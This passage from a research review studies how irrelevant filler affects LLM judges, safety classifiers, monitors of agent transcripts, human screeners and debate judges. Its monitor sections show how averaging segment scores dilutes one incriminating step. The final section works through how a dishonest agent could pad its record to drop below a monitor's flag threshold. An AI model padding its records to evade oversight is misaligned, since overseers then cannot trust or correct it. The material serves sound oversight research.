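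The experiment could also detect an effect in only one direction. The padding always went to the answer that had already lost, so if it made that answer look worse, the verdict stayed the same and no effect was recorded. The results for Qwen suggest that filler sometimes improved the verdict on a losing answer, but the experiment didn't measure how often it would have hurt a winning one. The pasta paragraph also named the assistant being evaluated, which may have influenced the judge in ways that other irrelevant text would not.

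Both judges are small and several generations old, as is Llemma-7B, a maths model that was given the same tests. The paper reports two conflicting sets of results for Llemma-7B on answers without added text, so the effect of filler on its judgments is unclear. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4-mini, but only on answers without added text, where it agreed with people 78% of the time.

### Steadier results from safety judges and long answers

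Irrelevant text had much less effect in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, a study of 13 judges by Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026). The judges classified requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. One set contained 194 requests that used slang or mentioned events from after July 2024, which most of the judges were unlikely to know from training. Each judge classified these requests under three conditions: alone, with an explanation of the unfamiliar term, and with an explanation that belonged to a different request.

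The right explanation raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a judge catches most of the unsafe requests and raises few false alarms.) The wrong explanation left most judges' scores almost unchanged, both on these requests and on 779 requests in four other languages, so the judges apparently used the extra text only when it helped.

However, a steady F1 score can hide verdicts that changed in opposite directions. In the multilingual set, judges kept their original verdict on more than 70% of requests after receiving relevant or irrelevant explanations, so nearly 30% of verdicts could have changed. Verdicts changed about twice as often in the set with new slang. They were also more likely to change when a request contained rare words, which suggests that extra text has more influence when a judge has less knowledge to rely on. Nemotron Safety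 Guard, a small model trained specifically to judge safety, was the most sensitive in all four of the study's comparisons.

The judges may resist filler partly because they rely on what they learned in training, which would also make them hard to correct with new instructions. When Alloula and colleagues changed the definition of "unsafe" in the judges' instructions, the judges changed only about 5% of their verdicts in the multilingual set, though the new definitions should have changed more than 15%.

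*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that length by itself had no consistent effect on the accuracy of four strong AI judges. The benchmark contains research reports, scientific surveys, stories and other texts that average more than 9,000 tokens, along with human experts' judgments of them. The researchers divided each of six datasets into four groups by length and measured the judges' accuracy on each group.

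The judges' accuracy generally fell with length on three datasets, which contained research reports, scientific surveys, and long pieces of reasoning with a final answer to check. On another set of research reports, accuracy peaked in the second-shortest group. Some judges did better with longer texts on creative writing, and medical reviews showed no clear pattern. The researchers compared existing texts rather than padding them, so the longer ones may have been easier or harder to judge for reasons other than length.

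One case from the benchmark looks more like credit for filler. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when a molecule's orientation was uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly on simulation software and general background, with only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26, and the human score was 5.87. Chen and colleagues conclude that the judge mistook broad coverage for a real answer. But one pair of scores can't show this, because the judge may give higher scores than people do in general. A stronger test would compare the long answer with a version containing only the sentences on orientation.

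### Why the results differ

Where the filler appears may matter most. Zhang and colleagues put it inside one of the answers being compared, where a judge could count it in that answer's favour. Alloula and colleagues put it in a note that accompanied the request, which the judge was not evaluating, so a bias towards longer answers did not apply.

The effect of a slight bias also depends on the kind of verdict. When two answers are close in quality, even a slight preference for length can decide which one wins. If the judge instead classifies a single request as safe or unsafe, an equally slight influence changes the verdict only if the request is borderline.

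Relevance is a less convincing explanation. Redundant sentences on the right topic can look like thoroughness, while an explanation of someone else's slang is obviously irrelevant. But the pasta paragraph was also irrelevant, and it reduced Qwen's agreement with people about as much as the redundant sentences did.

Differences between models probably explain part of the disagreement. Soumik's judges differed widely on the same padded answers, and many of the safety judges were larger or newer than the three that Zhang and colleagues tested with filler. No study varied the location, the type of verdict, the filler and the model separately, so it is unknown how much each contributes.

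### Judging whether there is enough evidence

The closest match to human dilution comes from a medical experiment. *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell when they had enough information to reach a conclusion. An overseer has to make a similar judgment about whether a transcript contains enough evidence to justify a flag.

The cases came from 15 scoring systems that doctors use. One of them, CHADS2, estimates the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being at least 75, and two points for a previous stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk. An 80-year-old with heart failure already has 2 points, so the risk is high whatever the missing facts are. The researchers call such a case determinable. If a patient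 has high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, and the record omits age and stroke history, the total could be anywhere from 1 to 4, so the case is undeterminable.

Models had to choose which of two cases, one of each kind, contained enough information. In each of the 120 pairs, both cases had facts missing. The researchers then added irrelevant text to one case, such as a sentence saying that the patient's mother had osteoarthritis. A doctor checked that none of the additions affected the score, so every pair had a correct answer that the added text could not change. In the experiments on student grades, by contrast, whether the text was irrelevant was a matter of opinion.

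Watanabe and colleagues measured the effect as the error rate when the undeterminable case contained filler minus the error rate when the determinable case contained it. A negative result means that models avoided the case with filler. The table gives this difference in percentage points for one added sentence (about 8 tokens) and for enough text to make the case about four times as long. The reasoning columns show results at the highest reasoning level the researchers tested.

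| Model | One sentence, no reasoning | Four times as long, no reasoning | One sentence, reasoning | Four times as long, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −20.8 | −23.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −16.7 | −34.2 | −0.8 | −8.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −35.8 | −68.3 | −10.0 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −34.2 | −66.7 | +2.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −19.2 | −56.7 | −4.2 | −7.5 |

When they answered without reasoning, all five models were more inclined to treat a case as undeterminable if it contained irrelevant text, and more text made the effect stronger. Qwen3.5-27B chose wrongly in 34% of the original pairs. Its error rate rose to 78% when the longest filler was in the determinable case, and fell to 10% when the same filler was in the undeterminable case, because avoiding the case with filler then led to the right answer.

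Most of this is a shift in preference, but the longest filler also seems to have made the models less able to tell the cases apart. If Qwen3.5-27B had become biased against filler without losing sensitivity, its two error rates would be 78% and about 6%. Its actual rates were 78% and 10%, which implies that it lost about 40% of its sensitivity. The same calculation gives a loss for all five models, though the size of each loss is uncertain with 120 pairs.

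Reasoning greatly reduced the effect. For Claude Opus 4.5 with the longest filler, the difference shrank from −34.2 points without reasoning to −17.5, −10.0 and −8.3 as the reasoning level rose. The −8.3-point difference was still statistically significant. GPT-5.5 at its highest level made errors in only 2–3% of these pairs, which left almost no room for filler to have an effect.

When the researchers also added one relevant fact that left the correct answer unchanged, every model became more likely to choose the case that contained it, so the models were not simply avoiding longer cases. For example, stating that the patient with high blood pressure is 68 fills a gap but does not settle the risk, because the history of stroke is still missing. With reasoning, this effect was 3.3 points for GPT-5.5 and between 13 and 19 points for the other models. Reasoning therefore protected much better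 against irrelevant text than against relevant facts that did not settle the question.

A model that judged each case by the average relevance of its sentences would make both errors, since irrelevant text lowers the average and a relevant fact raises it. This resembles the averaging explanation of human dilution, but the experiment did not directly test whether the models average. The models also chose between two cases instead of giving probabilities. Watanabe and colleagues used this format partly because comparisons amplify superficial influences, so a monitor that scores one transcript at a time may be less affected.

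The prompts were also very short, averaging only 267 tokens even with the longest filler, so a model could easily work through every fact in its reasoning. But on the long texts that Chen and colleagues used, reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's average accuracy as a judge from 57.6% to 52.5%, although it helped on some datasets.

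## Monitors: finding one incriminating step in a long record

A monitor usually has to find the evidence itself, whereas a doctor's scoring system specifies which facts to count and a debater points the judge to the evidence. Suppose an agent runs 400 commands, and one of them copies a password to an outside server. Anyone who saw that command on its own would flag it, so the main danger is that the monitor overlooks it among the other 399.

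### Combining scores from many segments

An operator can have a monitor read a long record in one pass, or have it score segments separately and then combine the scores. In the second case, the harm from filler depends on the rule for combining the scores.

Suppose a record has 50 segments. The one with the stolen password gets a suspicion score of 0.95, and the other 49 get 0.05 each. The mean is (0.95 + 49 × 0.05) / 50, or about 0.07, barely above the 0.05 of an innocent record. Another 50 harmless segments would lower it to about 0.06. The maximum is 0.95 in both cases because the lower scores don't affect it. An operator who takes the mean therefore dilutes the evidence in the same way that the averaging model describes in people.

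However, the maximum does not reflect how many segments look suspicious. A record with ten segments at 0.6 and forty at 0.05 has a mean of 0.16 and a maximum of 0.6. It is more suspicious than the record with the stolen password when judged by the mean, but less suspicious when judged by the maximum. The mean may be the better measure if an agent spreads its misconduct over many small steps.

Taking the maximum also produces more false alarms, because each extra segment is another chance for one. If a monitor wrongly flags a share q of innocent segments, and its errors are independent, it will flag a share

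1 − (1 − q)^n

of innocent records with n segments. A false-alarm rate of 1% per segment means that it flags about 39% of innocent 50-segment records. To hold the rate for whole records to 1%, the operator has to allow only about 0.02% per segment, and a monitor that strict will miss more real misconduct.

The table shows the loss in accuracy for a monitor with a d′ of 2.56 on single segments, which is enough to catch 90% of bad segments while falsely flagging 10% of innocent ones. Each bad record contains one bad segment. The last two columns give the share of bad records caught when the operator allows false alarms on 1% of innocent records.

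| Segments | Innocent records flagged at 1% per segment | Rate per segment that gives 1% per record | Bad records caught, using the maximum | Bad records caught, using the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 59% | 59% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.02% | 17% | 2% |
| 500 | 99% | 0.002% | 7% | 1% |

The maximum segment score performs poorly on long records, and the mean performs worse. Averaging over n segments divides the bad segment's excess score by n but divides random variation by only √n. The d′ for the whole record is therefore 2.56/√n, or 0.36 with 50 segments.

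Even an ideal reader would lose some certainty as the record gets longer. If exactly one segment of a dishonest agent's record is bad, and it is equally likely to be any of them, the likelihood ratio for the record is the average of the ratios for its segments. Suppose one segment has a ratio of 1,000 and the rest have a ratio of 1. The average is about 21 with 50 segments and 3 with 500. The longer record is weaker evidence because an honest agent that does more work is more likely to do something strange by chance. Only segments that could have contained the misconduct, such as extra work similar to the rest of the job, weaken the evidence in this way. An ideal reader can leave plainly irrelevant filler, such as a paragraph about the weather, out of the average.

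The false-alarm figures also depend on errors being independent. If a monitor misreads one harmless command every time it appears, its false alarms will be concentrated in the records that contain that command, and it will flag fewer than 39% of records overall. For the same reason, a hundred copies of one file listing should cause fewer false alarms than a hundred different listings.

### What happens when AI models read longer records

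A monitor that reads a whole record and gives one score doesn't explicitly use either rule, so only experiments can show how filler affects it. Very little direct evidence exists on pure filler in agent records. The ideal experiment would add irrelevant text to real records with known misconduct and measure hits and false alarms. The nearest studies use other kinds of text or don't add filler.

The closest study is Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. They gave three small open models numbered lists of sentences from social media posts and Wikipedia comments, and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. The harmful sentences were toxic, offensive or hateful, depending on the dataset. In one experiment, they kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200 sentences. As the lists grew,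 the models missed more of the harmful sentences, and a larger share of the sentences they picked were harmless.

The second of these results doesn't show that the models got worse. If a model always catches 80% of harmful sentences and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, about 89% of the sentences it flags will be harmful when a list has ten of each. When the list has ten harmful sentences and 190 harmless ones, only about 30% will be, although the model's ability hasn't changed.

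The fall in the share of harmful sentences found is more informative, but it could reflect a stricter threshold. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that the models named roughly the right number of sentences at every length. As an invented example, suppose a list of 20 sentences and a list of 200 each contain ten harmful ones. A model names ten sentences from each list and gets eight right in the short list and five in the long one. Its hit rate falls from 80% to 50%, but its false-alarm rate also falls, from 20% to 2.6%, so its d′ rises slightly, from 1.7 to 1.9. The researchers describe the models as losing sensitivity, but the results could also occur if the models stop once they have named an expected number of harmful sentences.

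They also had the models judge every sentence separately, which shows that flagging a record whenever any part of it looks bad can produce many false alarms. On a dataset in which 11% of the comments were toxic, Llama-3-8B caught 98% of the toxic comments but also flagged about 30% of the harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B caught 94% and flagged about 13%. If these errors were independent, Llama would raise at least one false alarm in 97% of records of ten harmless comments, and Qwen in 74%. The models missed more harmful sentences when they read many together, but in the shorter lists their flags could also be more accurate.

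In lists of about 1,500 tokens, Llama found harmful sentences most reliably in the first third and least reliably in the last third. This differs from the usual finding that models use information worst when it appears in the middle of a long text.

An agent's record is in some ways harder to judge than the text in the experiment with added sentences. That text always had at least ten harmful sentences, which made up at least one in twenty of the total, while an agent's record may have one incriminating step among hundreds. The sentences were also unrelated to each other, whereas a command in an agent's record may look suspicious only when read alongside the agent's instructions.

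In *ObjexMT*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of length on a different task. They used 2,817 transcripts of jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a chatbot to help with something harmful, often by hiding the real goal across several turns. Six models each read the transcripts and stated the user's goal in one sentence. GPT-4.1 then scored how similar each answer, including its own, was to the known goal. The researchers counted answers scoring at least 0.66 as correct, a cutoff they chose to match the labels of two human experts.

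The table shows the six models' average accuracy on transcripts grouped by number of turns (1–2, 3–4, 5–6, and 7 or more) and into quarters by number of characters.

| Grouped by | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 50% | 44% | 57% | 87% |
| Characters | 33% | 40% | 68% | 81% |

All six models did worse with three or four turns than with one or two, and best with seven or more. When the researchers grouped transcripts by character count instead, accuracy rose steadily with length. Neither pattern suggests that length makes it harder to work out the user's goal.

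But these transcripts also came from three different datasets, and the models averaged 24% on one of automatically generated attacks and 81% on one of attacks written by people. That gap is larger than the gap between the shortest and longest quarters of the transcripts, so a change in the mix of datasets with length could produce the whole pattern. Attackers also often restate their goal in later turns, so the extra text is often evidence rather than filler. And because every transcript contained an attack, the study couldn't measure false alarms.

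The paper also contradicts itself. Kim and colleagues write that accuracy drops at five or six turns, but in their table it is lowest at three or four. They give a median length of 688 characters, which is impossible if only a quarter of the transcripts are shorter than 1,500. They also report a weak negative correlation between length and accuracy, even though accuracy more than doubles from the shortest quarter to the longest.

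In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) found that two of seven monitors lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy as records grew longer, while the other five held steady or improved. Longer records can also reveal more. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) found that agents that took more steps to complete a hidden task generally left clearer evidence of it.

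### People searching for rare targets

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who search for rare objects, such as weapons in X-ray images of baggage. People miss a larger share of these objects when fewer images contain one, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe that found the effect in professionals too. Specialists missed 30% of cancers in normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

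*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test whether rarity changes people's threshold or their sensitivity. Each compared a condition in which 1–30% of trials had a target, usually 2–5%, with one in which about half did. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one was about 1.8 standard deviations higher, a very large effect. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting one.

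The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies tended to report larger shifts than big ones, a sign of possible publication bias. The shift was also larger in studies where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people may come to expect nothing. A person reviewing agent transcripts would rarely get such feedback, so the laboratory results may overstate the shift there.

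The conclusion that sensitivity stays the same is less secure because it relies on d′, which assumes that suspicion scores for good and bad cases are equally spread out. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) tested that assumption with 31 professional airport screeners, who examined 128 images, half of which contained a prohibited item. They made some decisions as usual and others under an instruction to report items more readily. The instruction should have changed only their threshold, but their d′ fell as well.

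One likely reason is that prohibited items vary in how hard they are to recognise, which spreads out the scores of the bad cases. An alternative measure allows for this:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s · z(false-alarm rate)].

Here s is the spread of scores for harmless bags divided by the spread for bags with a prohibited item. If the spreads are equal, s is 1 and dₐ equals d′. With s set to 0.6, a value suggested by earlier studies, the screeners' dₐ stayed constant when their threshold changed. A second experiment with 124 screeners gave an estimate of 0.5 for s.

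An unchanged d′ can hide a loss of ability. Suppose a reviewer starts at 90% hits and 10% false alarms, then becomes stricter until false alarms fall to 2%. If s is 0.6 and the reviewer's ability hasn't changed, hits should fall to 79% and d′ should rise from 2.56 to 2.87. If hits fall to 70% instead, d′ stays at about 2.56 even though the reviewer has become worse at the job. The steady d′ that Caruso and colleagues found may therefore hide some loss of ability. Misconduct by AI agents also ranges from blatant to subtle, so anyone testing how filler affects monitors should check more than d′.

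Some individual experiments have found a small loss of sensitivity even when it is measured with d′. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports lower sensitivity when targets were rare than when they were common, though the drop was far smaller than the shift in threshold.

People also search less thoroughly when targets are rare, looking directly at fewer objects in each image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Asking reviewers to flag weaker evidence would not help them notice something they never looked at. This could be a bigger problem with a transcript than with a bag, because a transcript may have thousands of lines and a tired reviewer can easily skip hundreds.

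Monitoring is also harder when there are many kinds of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players may also have been less familiar with the rarest items, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. A monitor looking for any kind of misconduct has a similar task, because each kind may be extremely rare even if misconduct as a whole is not.

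The low-prevalence effect is hard to reduce, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, but filler may not cause it. In most of these experiments, targets were rare because few images contained one. Filler makes bad steps rarer within a record without changing how many records are bad. It could make reviewers less willing to flag a step if they set their threshold by how often they come across bad steps. If they instead set it by how often a whole record turns out to be bad, filler shouldn't change the threshold, though it would still give them more to read and more reason to skim.

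## Debate: whether padding sways the judge and whether an opponent can correct it

If a debater pads a speech with irrelevant details, the opponent can tell the judge to ignore them. One sentence, such as "none of this helps you work out who had the key", could undo the effect of several paragraphs of filler. For that to work, the opponent must have a chance to reply, the judge must act on the reply, and the rebuttal must take less effort than the padding did.

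### What an opponent needs

Plain filler takes few words to answer, so under a fixed word limit it uses up more of its author's speech than the opponent's. Suppose each debater has 150 words per speech, and one uses 100 of them for irrelevant background. The other can dismiss it in 20 words and has 130 left for argument, while the first has only 50.

Distractors take more words to answer, because the opponent has to explain why each one doesn't count as evidence. If a debater makes ten 15-word claims that resemble evidence, and each takes 30 words to explain away, an opponent with the same word limit can answer only five and has no words left for their own case. The judge may then assume the opponent had no answer to the other five.

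An opponent also can't answer a point if the debate ends first. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran three-round debates between language models. Both debaters wrote at the same time in each round, so neither could reply to the other's last speech. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human debaters took turns after their opening statements, but the judge could stop the debate at any point, including straight after the openings.

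Even if the opponent promptly and accurately points out that a passage is irrelevant, the judge could agree and still be swayed by it, like the people in Meyvis and Janiszewski's product experiments.

### A test with detective stories

Liu and colleagues tested whether rhetoric sways people who judge AI debates. They took four short detective stories with known solutions and had language models argue over two suspects, the culprit and a plausible innocent person. Each debate had six speeches, in which both sides described the events, then made their accusations, then gave rebuttals. The judges read the debate but not the story.

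The researchers left one debate for each story unaltered. In each of the other 64, they rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four interventions. They applied each intervention equally often to the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a small bonus for picking the right side. The table shows how many percentage points each intervention moved verdicts towards the side that used it.

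| Intervention | What the rewritten side did | Shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Gave an extra supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Kept returning to a fact from its opening | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or technical terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | Used a common kind of faulty reasoning | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
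| All four pooled | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The pooled shift is statistically significant (p = 0.002), but none of the four individual shifts is. Verbosity came closest, with p = 0.052 before correcting for the four tests and 0.209 after, but only 72 people judged those debates. The four estimates are also too similar to show that one intervention works better than another.

The 8.6 points is half the gap between two groups of judges. People chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used an intervention, and 49.7% when the opponent did. In debates with no intervention, they chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time, so the interventions seem to have helped only the second speaker, by about 21 points. This difference between speakers may be due to chance, because only 72 people judged the debates with no intervention and the 70.8% has a margin of error of about 10 points.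 The preference for the first speaker is also hard to interpret, because there were only four stories and, in each one, the same suspect's accuser always spoke first.

These debates did very little to help people find the truth. About 51% of participants picked the right side, both with and without an intervention, and chance would be 50%. Presentation can influence a verdict more when judges can't tell which case is better, so the effect might be smaller in debates like those of Michael and colleagues, whose judges were right much more often.

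The steady accuracy is not reassuring either, because if interventions help the right and wrong sides equally often, their effects on accuracy should cancel out. If only dishonest debaters used them, a shift of 8.6 points would reduce accuracy from about 51% to about 43%.

### Extra length or an extra reason

The wordier side added a reason rather than filler, and this lengthened the accusation from three sentences to five and the rebuttal from five to seven. In a story about a stolen necklace, the extra reason for suspecting an innocent colonel was that he could have hidden the necklace in the large pockets of his baggy suit. One participant who read the wordier version chose the colonel's accuser and cited the pockets, so that person apparently responded to misleading evidence rather than to length.

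The experiment also didn't test whether an opponent can correct an intervention. Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, and the model that wrote them never saw the rewritten text, so it couldn't object that an argument was padded or fallacious. The 8.6-point figure therefore estimates the effect when nobody challenges the manipulation.

The existing rebuttal may sometimes have answered an added claim by luck. In the necklace story, the host took the colonel's coat when he arrived, so the colonel couldn't have used its pockets. The researchers had listed this as the main point in the colonel's defence, so his defender probably made it. If so, the participant who cited the pockets had the right answer available but didn't act on it.

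Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for their effect on AI judges. Six language models judged each manipulated debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated it again. In the verbosity debates that passed, the models changed 25 of their 96 verdicts, all towards the wordier side, as the selection required. The results therefore probably overstate the effect of ordinary wordiness. They may better indicate how wordiness from debaters trained to win would affect judges, because training would also favour whatever had swayed a judge.

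Recognising a manipulation might protect a judge even when the opponent says nothing. After giving their verdicts, participants said which side seemed more biased. The 88 who correctly named the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else who saw a manipulated debate. They picked the correct side about as often as the others (52% against 51%), which is unsurprising because half the manipulations supported the correct side.

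However, the question came after the verdict, so people may have called a side biased simply because they had rejected it. Nearly half of those who judged unmanipulated debates also reported noticing bias. Verbosity was the easiest intervention to identify, but only 21% of the people who saw it named both the side and the technique.

### Where judges went wrong in earlier debates

Earlier studies of debate did not add padding, but two of them looked at the debates that judges got wrong. Michael and colleagues examined about 24 such debates between human debaters. Khan and colleagues used similar science-fiction stories with AI debaters, mainly GPT-4-Turbo. Their human judges were right in 88% of debates and their best AI judge in 76%. The table shows how often the researchers noted each problem in debates that human judges got wrong. A debate could have more than one.

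| Problem | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The honest debater used evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| The judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| The honest debater didn't properly answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | not possible |
| The debate was hard to follow even for an attentive judge | 4% | 9% |

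In the debates they got wrong, judges seldom lost the thread because the debate was confusing, but they often missed something that was clearly there. Michael and colleagues found such lapses in only about 6% of all their human debates, and Khan and colleagues in about 3% of theirs. These debates were only around 1,000 words long, and a padded debate ten times that length would give judges many more chances to miss something. The researchers can't show that inattention caused the mistakes, because they did not examine correct verdicts in the same way, and judges may have overlooked just as much in the debates they got right.

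The most common problem in both studies was that the honest debater debated poorly. A debater who misses the best evidence in a story is unlikely to reliably expose an opponent's padding. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 debaters, judges rated how well they engaged with each other's arguments at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for human debaters.

GPT-4 also produced filler without being asked. In its debates, 35% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people. Judges were right in 78% of the GPT-4 debates and 84% of the human ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and GPT-4 also chose weaker evidence, so the effect of the repetition is unclear.

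Both studies limited the length of speeches, so their accuracy figures come from debates in which nobody could pad much. Khan and colleagues did this partly to control verbosity bias. When their AI debaters wrote arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, the GPT-4-Turbo judge favoured the longer ones. In their main debates they rejected any argument longer than 150 words.

Human judges may be less affected by length. In an early experiment, Khan and colleagues compared arguments of 80–110 words with ones of 300–350 words. They reported human accuracy between 86% and 92% in all their experiments where judges read a finished debate. If that range includes both lengths, tripling the text made little difference to accuracy. In a separate survey, 9 of 16 judges said longer arguments were easier to judge. But the longer arguments probably contained more useful content, so the comparison did not test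 the effect of filler.

More rounds give an opponent more chances to reply but also give the judge more to read. The weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became less accurate after two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks and found that the number of turns had little effect.

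Khan and colleagues report that AI judges did better when they saw only verified quotations than when they also saw the debaters' arguments. However, much of the argument text was an attempt to mislead, so it was not filler.

Kenton and colleagues also found some direct evidence that an opponent can correct a judge. In one version of their experiment, a model chose which answer to defend. When it chose the wrong answer, judges noticed the error much more often if a second model argued against it than if the first model argued alone. When it chose the right answer, having an opponent made judges slightly more likely to reject that answer. An opponent therefore helps most when the first model is often wrong.

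### Whether judges check what the opponent says

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined how AI judges respond to an opponent's criticism. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, all with answers that a program could check. One model proposed an answer, and a critic said whether it agreed. After both argued their positions, a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

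The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1 score, which is the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns show how often the judge had checked the answer itself when it reached a correct verdict, based on a reviewed sample.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain, in points | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
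| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings, mainly by persuading the judge to reject wrong answers. The other two judges gained nothing measurable and checked less themselves when a critic was present. Elasky and colleagues found that these judges tended to summarise what the critic said instead of testing it. Such a judge would gain little from an opponent's complaint about padding, because it probably wouldn't test that complaint either.

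The judge's behaviour may not fully explain why two pairings didn't benefit. In both, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so even a careful judge had little to gain from listening to it. Five pairings are too few to separate these explanations. The size of the benefit also depended on the set-up. For the first pairing, a simpler prompt for the judge reduced the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. In another test of that pairing, using Qwen3.5-122B as the judge reduced the gain to 3.3 points, because the stronger judge needed less help.

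Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. For the three pairings that benefited, removing the later speeches changed at most 6% of verdicts and had no measurable effect on the judge's score. This suggests that a later rebuttal may do little to undo the effect of padding, but the researchers had not told the proposers to pad their speeches, so the rebuttals may have had little to correct.

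Elasky and colleagues found that adding a second proposer, which defended its own answer separately, was no substitute for a critic. It made no significant difference to Qwen3.5-35B's score but reduced Qwen3-4B's by 5.6 points. More one-sided text may therefore confuse a weak judge, even when none of it is filler.

### When a weak case helps the other side

Padding can also backfire without any reply from the opponent. McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) ran four experiments in which people heard both sides of a dispute. A case that people judged weak but supportive on its own often increased their confidence in the opposing side. This was more likely when the case they heard first was strong.

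McKenzie suggests that people expect each side to present a biased selection of the evidence, so they hold its case to a demanding standard. As an invented example, suppose a judge expects a competent advocate's case to be worth at least 6 out of 10. A case worth 7 raises the judge's confidence in that side, but a case worth 3 lowers it, even though it contains some real support. When a weak case was clearly unbiased, it moved people toward the side it supported.

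Debaters are openly partisan, so judges are likely to hold them to the demanding standard. An opponent could make a padded speech more likely to backfire by pointing out how weak its points are.

However, McKenzie's experiments tested whole cases, not the effect of adding weak points to a strong one. In Liu and colleagues' debates, an added reason seemed to help the side that used it, though the result was uncertain. The added reasons were the second-best evidence a language model could find in each story, so they may have met the judge's standard, which plain filler or an obviously weak point might not.

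### Arguments that neither debater can fault

Filler is easier for an opponent to counter than an obfuscated argument, which is a long chain of plausible steps that leads to a false conclusion through a mistake neither debater can locate. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to tell the judge which step is wrong.

An opponent needs only a sentence to dismiss filler, because the argument stands without it. The opponent can't dismiss a step in an obfuscated argument as irrelevant, because the conclusion doesn't follow without that step. If a debater uses filler to hide a mistake that the opponent can find, ordinary debate can still handle it, provided the opponent points to the faulty line and the judge checks it.

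Suppose an argument depends on all 100 of its steps, and each step independently has a 99% chance of being true. The chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.99^100, or about 37%. But a judge who examines any one step will almost certainly find nothing wrong with it. An opponent who insists there is a mistake somewhere but can't point to it may look like the one who is bluffing.

Elasky and colleagues mention a proposed solution, prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in 2025. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, says how probable each smaller claim is and doesn't have to find the mistake. In the example, giving every step a probability of 99% is enough to show that the conclusion is doubtful. But an honest prover also needs an argument that can withstand small doubts about each step, and some true claims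 may not have one.

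## Whether a dishonest agent gains by adding irrelevant material

An opponent can object to padding in a debate, but an agent usually writes its record with nobody to contradict it. A dishonest agent gains from padding if it leads an overseer to give real evidence less weight. The agent could also lose, because the overseer may ask why the padding is there.

### Who gains from each effect

Dilution pulls a judgment towards uncertainty, so it helps anyone the evidence is against and hurts anyone who has to make a strong case. The averaging monitor described earlier put the probability of dishonesty at 0.77 after two incriminating items, and at 0.68 after three neutral items were added. If it flags every agent at 0.70 or above, adding the neutral items lets the agent avoid a flag, even though its conduct is the same.

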